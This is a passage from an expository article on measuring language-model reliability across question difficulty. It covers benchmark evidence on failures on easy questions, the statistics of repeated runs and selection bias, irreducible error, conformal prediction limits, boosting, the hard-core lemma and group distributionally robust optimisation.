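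This arithmetic limits what existing studies could have found. Zhou and colleagues divided their questions by difficulty into 30 groups of equal size. Their 3,142 addition problems make groups of about 105, so even a perfect result in the easiest group would only have shown that the error rate was below about 3%. Their 730 practical tasks make groups of about 24, which raises that bound to about 12%. Groups of these sizes could reveal frequent failures on easy questions, but they were too small to prove that failures were rare.

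The trials must also be independent, and repeated attempts at one question are not. Akimitsu collected 45,402 answers, but to only 60 problems. The main result, the effect of adding irrelevant information, has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. Treating every answer as independent would have put that error at about half a point. Narrowing the uncertainty about a region takes new questions, because repeated runs mostly measure how consistent the model is on the existing ones.

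Finally, when a reference answer is wrong, a correct model answer is counted as an error. After the human test, Kelly and colleagues dropped 115 of their 251 groups of related questions for problems such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. Every group had started from a question that most raters answered correctly, so agreement among raters didn't guarantee a usable question. A developer who wants to verify an error limit of 1% needs reference answers that are wrong much less often than that.

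### Repeating each question

A model with 80% accuracy on one run might always answer the same 80% of questions correctly, or it might have an 80% chance of answering each question correctly. These two cases need different remedies, and only repeated runs can distinguish them. The share of questions answered correctly on every run stays at 80% in the first case, but in the second it falls to 41% over four runs and 11% over ten.

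A consistency score therefore means little without the number of runs. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions meant to be trivial for people, such as whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car across the street. The best model was right 80.3% of the time and got 74.0% of the questions right on every run. The paper describes ten runs per question but also 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has an 86% chance of getting it right on all of three runs and a 60% chance on all of ten, so the 74.0% is hard to interpret. BrainBench also has no formal human baseline, so the claim that its questions are easy rests on Tang's judgment.

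A model can be very inconsistent even when its average accuracy looks good. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter score called reliable@10. On instructions that limited the number of words, GPT-5 scored 96.0% on ordinary accuracy and 88.0% on reliable@10, while the smaller Qwen3-32B scored 83.1% and 40.0%. *Beyond accuracy* reports a more extreme case from a test of twelve models for automating educational assessment. Several were flawless on the runs they completed but failed entirely on at least one of three runs, so a test with a single run could have ranked them among the best.

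The error curve also depends on the model's settings. Kelly and colleagues organized their questions into groups of four closely related ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 97.5% of the mathematical groups right on every attempt at high reasoning effort, but only 55.1% at low effort. On images, the same change lowered its score by only about 3 points. A developer who measures at one setting and deploys at another may have the wrong curve.

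### The 2024 finding

Zhou and colleagues tested whether larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, had at least a range of easy questions on which they could be trusted. They asked models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families each question in 15 phrasings and collected about 4.2 million answers. They sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant (the model gave no real answer).

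Accuracy fell with difficulty, as expected, but models were unreliable even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest group of any task, after adjusting the science scores for guessing. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The one clear exception to the unreliability on easy questions was GPT-4 on science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Instruction-tuned models were right more often than untuned ones, but also wrong more often, because they rarely gave non-answers. Yael Moros-Daval, a co-author, says in a Universitat Politècnica de València news release that even simple tasks offer no "safe zone" where users can fully rely on the models.

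Zhou and colleagues wanted errors that users could predict, and did not treat equal error as the ideal. One of their measures, difficulty concordance, is highest for a model that succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails on everything beyond it. Model B, which has an 8% error rate on both easy and hard inputs, would score badly on this measure. They complained that the models they studied had neither predictable errors nor an error-free region.

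These results are dated. The newest models in the study are from 2023, and the researchers excluded models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later posted examples from four newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Such pairs show that a model can solve a hard question and fail an easier one, but not how often this happens, because the researchers picked them for the contrast.

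### Irrelevant information

A more recent experiment suggests that a model's accuracy may be fragile on problems it treats as routine. Akimitsu tested 38 models on the 60 economics problems, with and without a short passage that looked relevant but did not affect the answer. Akimitsu also varied whether the prompt asked for an explanation, and ran each model five times on every version. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, from 58.7%. Models that reason by default were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by about as much as that of the others.

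The models had rated the difficulty of the original problems in separate calls, without solving them. Sorting by these ratings avoids the flaw in sorting by errors.

| Model's rating of the problem | Accuracy without the passage | Accuracy with it | Never solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
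| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

The drop is nearly 18 points on the problems rated easiest and 6 on those rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model that failed a problem on all ten attempts without the passage cannot do worse with it. The last column shows how often this happened. When Akimitsu left these cases out, the drop still shrank as the rated difficulty rose, but the trend was only marginally significant. Models also rated the problems about 0.2 points out of 10 easier with the passage, though this could be chance.

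The experiment is weak evidence for the 2024 finding, because Zhou and colleagues studied questions that people find easy, and few people find graduate microeconomics easy. It does show that a model's own difficulty ratings cannot identify questions it will answer reliably, since models got wrong a third of the problems they rated easiest, even without the distraction. It also shows that an error curve measured on clean questions can understate the error on the cluttered ones that users may send.

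### Inconsistency and long tasks

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in different ways. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

This variance is between repeated answers from one fixed model, whereas Chen and colleagues measured variance between training sets. Bias is the error of the model's average answer. A model's error is all bias if it always picks the same wrong option, and mostly variance if its answers are scattered. The researchers took at least 30 answers per question in most experiments. They then calculated the share of total error due to variance, which they call error-incoherence.

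They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In every case, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Longer reasoning partly reflects harder questions, so they also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning than the median were less consistent than the rest, though about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer on attempts that are already going wrong. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced inconsistency for all but one of them.

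To study the effect of model size, the researchers sorted general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate at every level, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy.

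A rising share of variance does not mean that a model is getting less reliable. If a small model has 10 points of error from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger one has 2 and 6, the share of variance rises from 50% to 75% while total error falls from 20 points to 8. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether models can be trusted on easy questions. Its results are relevant to measuring the hard end of the curve, where tasks are long and errors inconsistent. Repeated runs are most valuable there because one run is least useful for predicting the next. On easy questions, larger models tend to repeat the same mistake, so adding a new question is more useful than repeating an old one.

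### Easy questions in 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* is the most direct recent test of models on easy questions. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants with changes such as new names or a different layout. Kelly and colleagues had 18 models answer each question six times. From these answers they estimated how often a model would be right on a single attempt, on four attempts in a row at the same question, and on all 16 attempts at a family, four for each question.

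| Model | One attempt | Four of four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one attempt and averaged 86% on the strictest measure. A model that was right 97% of the time and failed at random would get all 16 answers right for only about 60% of families, so the actual failures were concentrated in fewer questions. GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were especially concentrated. Its score barely changed between one attempt and four, so nearly all of its errors were on questions it failed almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strictest measure came from questions a model failed on all six attempts, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

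A model's failures were hard to predict from its answers to related questions, but easier to predict from other models' failures. For each of the 12 best models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six attempts. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three questions together produced only 11 wrong answers. Dividing inputs by skill would put all four questions in the same region and hide which one causes most of the errors, but a difficulty measure based on many models would identify it.

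The nine best models got 83% to 97% of text-only families entirely right, but only 64% to 89% of families with images. Zhou and colleagues used only text, so the comparison with 2024 should rest mainly on the text-only results.

For current models, these results support part of the 2024 finding. The best models still fail some questions that most people can answer, and they fail some of those every time. But the claim that models aren't improving on easy questions no longer seems right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on 85.7% of single attempts, and its successor, Fable 5.2, on 93.4%. People don't meet a standard of zero errors either. The human raters, who worked without calculators, were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions, less often than the best models were on the full set.

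### What selecting for failure does

*Humanity's First Exam* cannot show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required a failure on each variant from a panel of seven models. When they later cut each family from five questions to four, they usually dropped the variant that models passed most often.

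An invented example shows how much this kind of selection can matter. In a pool of 10,000 easy questions, every model succeeds 99.9% of the time on 9,900 questions and 60% of the time on the other 100, so the average error rate is 0.5%. Five models attempt each question four times, and only questions with at least one failure in those 20 attempts are kept. The selected set has about 296 questions: nearly all of the 100 with the 60% success rate, and about 196 others on which a model failed by chance. The average error rate in this set is nearly 14%, about 27 times the rate in the original pool. Someone who saw only the selected set couldn't calculate the original 0.5% without knowing how many questions had been removed.

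Choosing questions that a model failed puts that model at a disadvantage compared with other models, for the same reason that the 200 failed questions in the earlier example looked hard. Kelly and colleagues largely avoided this problem, since 16 of their 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions. Those models' failures are new evidence that the questions are difficult for models in general. The comparison between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 is fair in this respect because neither was on the panel.

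The filter may also have contributed to the reversed order of difficulty between people and models. Models are strong in mathematics, so a question has to be unusual or tedious to make one of them fail, and people also make mistakes on tedious questions. An ordinary question is enough in areas where models are weak, such as counting objects. Selecting questions that models fail could therefore make the mathematical questions harder for people than the visual ones, even if people found ordinary questions of both kinds equally easy.

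A proper test of the 2024 finding on current models would need easy questions that nobody had picked based on how models answered them, such as a random sample of users' questions sorted by a human measure of difficulty. If a model answered 300 different questions in the easiest region without failing, its developer could say that the error rate there was below about 1%. That would not show that the region was error-free, but users could compare the figure with the error limit they need.

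## Working out whether equal error is possible

Whether a system can be equally reliable everywhere depends first on how much irreducible error each region has. Suppose that it is 1% on the easy 90% of inputs and 20% on the hard 10%. The lowest achievable average error is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

No model can get below 20% error on the hard inputs, so a model with equal error must also be wrong on at least 20% of the easy ones. That makes 200 errors per 1,000 inputs instead of 29. All 171 extra errors fall on easy inputs, and the answers to hard inputs don't improve.

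An error limit has the same floor, since no model can keep its error below 20% in both regions. But a limit of 20% allows the error on easy inputs to stay at 1%. The lowest possible worst-group error is also 20%, so a model with 20% error in both regions ties with the best possible predictor on that measure. A developer who minimizes worst-group error therefore needs a second criterion, such as average error, to choose the better of the two.

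Chen and colleagues prove that if two groups differ in irreducible error, a model can have equal expected error in both only if it departs from the best possible predictor or gets more information about the inputs. They consider giving up accuracy for equal error justified only when the model is already close to the best possible and nothing more can be measured. In clinical tasks such as scoring the severity of an illness, they consider it unethical to equalize errors by randomizing predictions.

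### Equal excess error

It is more sensible to equalize excess error, which is the error above the lowest achievable rate. The best possible predictor has none in either region, so this goal doesn't require deliberate mistakes. If the lowest achievable error rates are 1% on easy inputs and 20% on hard ones, a model with error rates of 3% and 22% has 2 points of excess error in each region. A model with rates of 3% and 30% has 2 points on easy inputs and 10 on hard ones, so better training could help more on the hard inputs.

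The choice of baseline matters, however. Developers often have to compare a model with the best available model for each region instead of the best possible predictor. Agarwal and Zhang give an example in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* where this goes wrong. With their small constant set to 0.01, the three available models have these losses on two data sources:

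| Model | Loss on source 1 | Loss on source 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Minimizing the worst regret selects model 2, which does 0.01 better than model 3 on source 1 but 0.5 worse on source 2. This happens because model 1 sets a baseline of zero loss on source 1 that no model can match without failing completely on source 2. Minimizing the worst raw loss selects model 3, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

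Irreducible error is also hard to estimate. Measuring it directly would take many outcomes for the same input, such as a thousand patients with identical records. Real records are mostly unique, and with only one outcome for each, researchers cannot tell chance from a complicated but exact rule. Chen and colleagues note that without assumptions about the data, no estimate of the noise is guaranteed to converge to the true value. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers usually don't have the best possible classifier to compare with. They can approximate the noise from similar inputs, but only if those inputs have similar chances of each answer.

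Comparing two models in the same region avoids the problem because the irreducible error cancels. If one model has an error rate of 30% there and the other 24%, their excess errors differ by 6 points whatever the noise. But checking for equal excess error means comparing different regions, where the irreducible error does not cancel.

One workaround is to train a separate model for each region and use its loss as the baseline, as *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* does. The separate model can't beat the best available model for that region, so the baseline tends to be too high and the estimated excess too low. The baseline is likely to be furthest off in rare regions, which have the least data. If training has neglected such a region, its high loss may be mistaken for noise in the data.

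Noise also increases the amount of data needed. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study a learner that draws examples from k sources and must keep its excess error below ε on every one. All sources share the same best classifier, which belongs to a class of VC dimension d. This dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible the class is. Without noise, about (d + k)/ε examples are enough. With a constant level of noise, the requirement in the worst case is about

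d/ε + k · min(1/ε², d/ε)

If each source's irreducible error is unknown and the learner must come within ε of it, the learner needs at least another k√d/ε examples in the worst case. For d = 10,000, k = 1,000 and ε = 1%, the three totals are 1.1 million, 11 million and 21 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The learner needs the additional examples to check the error rate for each source. Measuring an error rate of about 20% to within one percentage point takes about 6,000 answers, far more than the 300 answers without a mistake that would rule out an error rate of 1%.

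### Mixing models

Even without noise, there may be no single model that does well in every region. Choosing between models at random can help. Suppose that model 1 has an error rate of 0% in region A and 40% in region B, while model 2 has 40% in A and 10% in B. Each has a worst-group error of 40%. If the system uses model 1 with probability p and model 2 otherwise, its expected error rates are

- Region A: 40(1 − p)%
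- Region B: 40p + 10(1 − p) = (10 + 30p)%

These are equal at p = 3/7, where both are about 22.9%.

No other mixture of the two models has a lower worst-group error. If region A has a weight of 3/7 and region B has a weight of 4/7, both models have a weighted error of 22.9%. Every mixture of them has the same weighted error, so its error must be at least 22.9% in one of the regions.

This is a case of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, apply it to a game where one player picks a model and the other picks an input. The first player loses 1 if the model gets the input wrong and 0 otherwise. Both may choose at random, and the theorem states that

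min over mixtures of models, max over inputs, of expected error
= max over weightings of inputs, min over models, of weighted error

If, for every weighting of the inputs, some model has weighted average error at most e, then some random mixture of models has expected error at most e on every input. A single mixture chosen in advance therefore does as well in the worst case as a model chosen after seeing the weighting.

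The condition must hold for every weighting, including one that puts all the weight on the noisiest input, so e can't be lower than the highest irreducible error. The guarantee covers only the average error on each item being weighted. In the example those items are two regions, so the mixture has an expected error of 22.9% across region B, but it will always get a question in B wrong if both models do. The system must also make a new random choice of model for each query. If a developer chooses once and deploys that model, users get 40% error in one of the two regions.

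Equalizing error can still raise the average error substantially. If region A holds 90% of the inputs, model 1 has an average error of 4%, while the equal-error mixture has 22.9%. Limiting error to 30% in each region raises the average less. Using model 1 with probability 2/3 meets that limit, with errors of 13.3% in A and 30% in B, for an average of 15%.

A random mixture can also give different answers to the same question. *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) proves that converting such a mixture into one deterministic predictor that works on all the data sources is computationally hard in general, even when ordinary average-case training is easy. The paper also proves that an efficient conversion exists under a certain structural condition.

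### Boosting as a game

A vote among the models is deterministic, and it can do better than a random choice. Suppose there are three training examples and three models, each of which gets a different example wrong. However the examples are weighted, at least one has a third of the weight or less, so the model that gets it wrong has a weighted error of at most a third. Picking one of the three models at random gives an expected error of a third on every example. But two of the three models are right on each example, so a majority vote makes no errors.

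Boosting is a general way to build such a vote. Freund and Schapire assume a weak learner, a training procedure that can always do slightly better than guessing. For any weighting of the examples, it returns a model with a weighted error of at most 1/2 − g, where g is some fixed positive number. By the minimax theorem, some mixture of models then has an expected error below one half on every example. In other words, a weighted majority of the models is right on every example. Their algorithm finds a suitable vote as follows:

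1. Give every example the same weight.
2. Have the weak learner train a model on the weighted examples.
3. Multiply the weight of each example that this model gets right by a fixed number below 1, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then take a majority vote of all the models.

Examples that earlier models got wrong have more influence on later models. With n examples, about (4/g²) ln n rounds are enough for the vote to be right on all of them. For 10,000 examples and models that are right 60% of the time (g = 0.1), that is about 3,700 rounds. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) extends the result to yes-or-no questions where some errors carry a larger penalty than others. A weak learner either does no better than a suitable random guess or is strong enough for boosting to eliminate the penalty.

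The weak-learner assumption rules out some kinds of noise. If the same input appears twice with opposite labels, putting half the weight on each copy gives every model a weighted error of exactly one half, so no weak learner exists for such data. If a mislabeled input appears only once, boosting may succeed, but the vote then reproduces the wrong label.

A model can be right on every training example and still fail on unseen inputs. For example, a table that stores the training answers is right on all of them but has no answers for other inputs. Freund and Schapire point out that the error on new inputs needs a separate bound, for instance from VC theory. Such a bound applies to the average error. Extending a limit on the loss of each training example to new inputs requires a learnability theorem with its own assumptions.

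### Why no guarantee holds at every input

Some regions may not appear in the training data at all. If a region has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that 10,000 random samples contain nothing from it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 37%

If all inputs came from 10,000 such regions, the sample would miss about 3,700 of them, and 37% of future inputs would come from regions with no training examples. Reweighting the sample can't help, because it contains nothing from those regions. Unless something connects an unseen region to the rest, the training algorithm will produce the same model regardless of the correct answers in that region.

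Some systems return a set of possible answers and make an error when the correct one isn't in it. Such a system can always make fewer errors by returning larger sets, but a set containing every possible answer is useless. Conformal prediction is a standard method for choosing the size. For numerical predictions, it sets aside n examples not used in training and records the distance between the model's prediction and the true value for each. If the target error rate is α, it takes the kth smallest distance, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up, and turns each new prediction into an interval that extends that far in both directions. With 99 examples and α = 10%, this is the 90th smallest distance. The distance for a new example from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the true value falls outside the interval at most 10% of the time.

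This works for any model and any distribution of data, but only on average. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. Intervals that contain the true value for 95% of all patients could still miss it for every patient under 25.

A patient would prefer a guarantee that applies to people with exactly the same record. Building on Lei and Wasserman's *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012), Vovk (2012) proves in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that no useful method can offer this without assumptions about the distribution. If a method keeps its error rate below 5% at essentially every input, whatever the distribution, then its intervals for numerical answers are infinitely long at least 95% of the time. This holds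 at almost every input that has no chance of recurring exactly. When the answer is one of ten labels, its prediction sets contain at least 9.5 labels on average. A system that ignores the input could do equally well by listing all ten labels 95% of the time and none otherwise.

The reason is the same as for unseen regions. Suppose a method often leaves the answer y out of its set at an input x. Now suppose instead that y is the correct answer in a tiny area around x. If the area is small enough, the training data will almost certainly contain nothing from it, so the method will return the same sets as before and break its guarantee. The method can only avoid this by including y, and the same argument applies to every other possible answer. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for estimating the mean or median outcome at each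 input.

Inputs that recur exactly are an exception. If thousands of people ask an identical question, a developer can use those cases alone to estimate how often the system gets it wrong. Methods can also get around the result by assuming that nearby inputs have similar distributions of answers. If that assumption holds, they can approach the target at each input as the data grow.

Under stronger assumptions, a learner can guarantee individual answers. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the correct rule belongs to a known class and that the training labels contain no mistakes. The learner keeps every rule in the class that fits the data, answers when all of them agree, and otherwise abstains. For example, suppose the answer changes from no to yes at some unknown number, and the training data contain a "no" at 3 and a "yes" at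 7. The learner can guarantee its answers up to 3 and from 7 upward, but must abstain in between. No other learner can guarantee more under the same assumptions. The guarantee does not hold if the correct rule lies outside the class.

### Guarantees for groups

A natural compromise is to require a low error rate in every group above a certain size. Barber and colleagues consider a limit of 5% in every possible group that contains at least 10% of patients. A developer can meet this limit by reducing the average error rate to 0.5%. Even if all the errors fell in one group with 10% of patients, that group's error rate would be 5%. The paper's main result is that no method can do essentially better than this without assumptions. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, intervals with a 0.5% error rate are about 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

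An average error guarantees only a little about the error on individual inputs. Colombo (2026) shows in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that if the average error is at most α, then the error is at most α/s on at least a share 1 − s of the inputs. For example, an average of 5% means that at least 90% of inputs have an error of 50% or less. The best possible predictor from the start of this section, with its average of 2.9%, must have an error of 29% or less on at least 90% of inputs, but the bound doesn't identify the remaining 10%.

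Knowing how much the error varies between inputs gives a tighter bound. If its variance is V, the limit for a share 1 − s of the inputs becomes

α + √(V(1 − s)/s)

Colombo estimated how much the error rate of conformal predictors varies across photographs in CIFAR-10, a set of small labeled photographs, and found a variance of about 0.007 with a 5% target. If that estimate were exact, the bound on the error rate for 90% of inputs would fall from 50% to about 30%. But the method estimates the error rate at each photograph from only about eight similar ones, so chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.006 even if the true rate were 5% everywhere. Averaging over similar photographs can also hide real differences between them. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about how uneven the errors are.

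Much stronger guarantees are possible for groups that the developer chooses in advance. Vovk gives the example of a system that is wrong 5% of the time overall, but 10% of the time for men and never for women. Ranking each new case only against held-out examples from the same group limits the error rate in each group to 5%. A group needs at least 19 held-out examples before the method can return a finite interval at that level, and at least 99 for a limit of 1%. A system that can abstain may similarly use a separate threshold for each group.

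More recent methods allow groups to overlap, so one patient can count as a woman, a smoker and a person over 60. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) adds some randomness to the prediction sets to achieve exactly the target error rate in every group of any finite collection, without assumptions about the distribution. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) also handles partial group membership and groups that depend on the correct answer as well as the input.

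These methods can equalize error rates even when irreducible error differs, because they can return larger sets of answers for harder inputs. Suppose a system gives a single answer to every easy input and is wrong 1% of the time, while every hard input is a yes-or-no question on which the best single answer is wrong 20% of the time. The system can reduce its error on hard inputs to 1% by returning "yes or no" for 95% of them and a single answer for the other 5%. The error rates are then equal, but users with hard questions usually get an answer that tells them nothing.

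The collection of groups can't be too varied. Barber and colleagues measure its variety by its VC dimension, treating each group as a rule that labels inputs as members or non-members. If a slightly stricter version of this dimension is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of examples, the intervals must be as wide as if the guarantee had to hold for every possible group. For example, suppose each group is defined by whether a weighted sum of a patient's measurements exceeds some cutoff. With 1,000 examples, these groups are too varied once there are 2,001 measurements per patient. Roughly speaking, useful intervals are possible when the dimension is far below the number of examples in the smallest group. Even then, a guarantee covers only the average within a group, so a smaller group inside it may still have a high error rate.

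### Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma

Equal error may also be out of reach because the available models are too weak, even with unlimited data and no noise. One might hope that different models would then fail on different inputs, so that a vote could remove the errors, as it did with the three models above. The hard-core lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, describes what must be true when no such vote succeeds. It concerns yes-or-no questions whose answers the input fully determines. Gopalan, Prabhakaran and Tankala (2026), in *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels*, state it as a choice between two cases. For any class of models and any error rate h, at least one of these holds:

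- **Easy case:** a vote among a limited number of models from the class is wrong on at most a share h of the inputs.
- **Hard case:** there is a hard core, with at least a share 2h of the inputs, on which no model in the class does noticeably better than a coin flip.

For example, if no such vote gets its error below 5%, the hard core contains at least a tenth of the inputs. Guessing on a tenth of the inputs produces errors on 5% of all inputs, so the core can account for all of the error. Impagliazzo's original version had a core half this size, and Thomas Holenstein proved the larger size in 2005. Strictly, the core is a weighting that may include some inputs only partly, but in many cases it can be turned into an ordinary set.

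The two cases resemble the two sides of the minimax theorem. Either some combination of models does well on nearly all inputs, or there is a weighting of the inputs under which every model does badly. Unlike in the minimax theorem, the lemma's weighting must be spread over a substantial share of the inputs, so a few odd questions can't make up a core.

If a developer treats the core as a region, equal error for any single model in the class means an error rate of nearly 50% everywhere. But the lemma proves only that the core exists. If its inputs are scattered across many topics and user groups, error rates by topic could still be equal and fairly low.

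A high error rate in every individual model also doesn't prove that a hard core exists. Each of the three models above was wrong on a third of the examples, yet their vote was perfect. Before concluding that a hard core exists, a developer would have to know that votes among roughly ln(1/h)/ε² models fail, ignoring a constant factor, where ε is the advantage over a coin flip that counts as noticeable. With h = 5% and ε = 5 percentage points, that is about 1,200 models.

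Gopalan and colleagues extend the lemma to questions with more than two answers and to other measures of loss. In place of the core, they use the amount of noise that must be added to the correct answers before no model in the class can find a pattern in them. Less noise is needed when the questions are harder for the class. With a core of 10%, replacing the answers to the other 90% with coin flips is enough, which changes 45% of all answers. If a model in the class gets everything right, every answer must be randomized, which changes 50%.

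The correct answers on the core have no added noise, but *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) describes them as indistinguishable from a random function for tests of about the same complexity as the models. If every model in a class fails on a region, a developer therefore can't tell from those failures whether the error is irreducible or the models are too weak. A larger model or more computation could help only if the models are too weak.

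## Training against the worst group

If a region's error is above its irreducible error, a developer can try to lower it by changing what training minimizes. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this for a list of regions, or groups, that the developer defines in advance. Instead of the mean loss over all examples, it minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over models f, max over groups g, of L_g(f)

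Here L_g(f) is the mean loss on the training examples in group g. An equivalent version uses weights q₁ to q_m, which are never negative and add up to 1:

min over models f, max over weights q, of q₁L₁(f) + … + q_m L_m(f)

For any model, the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group, so both versions of the objective have the same value. Training then resembles the game behind the minimax theorem, with an imaginary adversary choosing the mix of groups. A group's share of the data doesn't appear in the objective, so a group with 1% of the examples can count for as much as one with 99%.

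### One step of the algorithm

An earlier algorithm simply picked the worst group at each step, which was sometimes unstable. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, shift the weights gradually instead. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, pick a training example from it, and compute the model's loss on that example.
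2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η controls how quickly the weights change.
3. Divide every weight by the total, so that the weights add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on the example, with a step proportional to the group's new weight.

Suppose there are two groups, easy and hard, with weights of 0.5 each. Their losses are 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.5. Updating both groups at once gives:

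- Easy: 0.5 × exp(0.1) = 0.553
- Hard: 0.5 × exp(0.6) = 0.911

The total is 1.464, so the new weights are 0.38 and 0.62. The hard group's loss has 62% of the influence on the next change to the model. In average-case training, a hard group with 10% of the examples would have 10%. If the losses after that change are 0.25 and 1.0, the next weights are 0.29 and 0.71.

The weights stop changing when all groups have the same loss, because every weight then grows by the same factor. If the hard group's loss can't fall as low as the easy group's, its weight keeps rising toward 1. This is useful if more training would help the hard group. If the hard group's loss is high because of noise, the algorithm takes weight from the easy group without helping the hard one, as in Agarwal and Zhang's coin-flip example.

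For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the average of the models visited during training approaches the lowest possible worst-group loss. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Their bound also grows with the number of groups, so doubling that number requires at least four times as many steps for the same guarantee. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence for using group DRO on them is experimental. Its running time is within 5% of ordinary training.

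### Three datasets with shortcuts

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks where a shortcut works for most of the data. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds in bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the model must recognize blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in this dataset often contain words such as "never", which a model can use as a shortcut.

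Each group combines a correct answer with a shortcut feature, as in "waterbird on land". The table shows accuracy on test data. "Full fit" means training continued until the model fitted its training data almost perfectly.

| Dataset | Average-case, full fit: average | Average-case, full fit: worst group | Group DRO, full fit: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: worst group | Group DRO, stopped early: average |
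|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 76.9% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 88.3% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 66.4% | 77.7% | 81.4% |

When models were fully trained, group DRO helped on Waterbirds but made almost no difference on the other two datasets. When training stopped early, it raised worst-group accuracy on all three. Its average accuracy was then about 1 to 3 points lower than that of average-case models that also stopped early, and on Waterbirds it was 4 points lower than that of the fully trained average-case model.

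Early stopping mattered because a large network can memorize its training data. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst one, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce, even though the network still makes errors on new inputs.

Regularization, such as early stopping or a penalty on large parameter values, keeps the model from fitting every training example, so the training objective determines which ones it fits. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, the model trained to minimize average loss fitted only 36% of the worst group's training images and classified 21% of that group's test images correctly. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 97.5% and 84.6%. Regularization alone lowered accuracy on the worst group, and group DRO alone improved it little on two of the three datasets.

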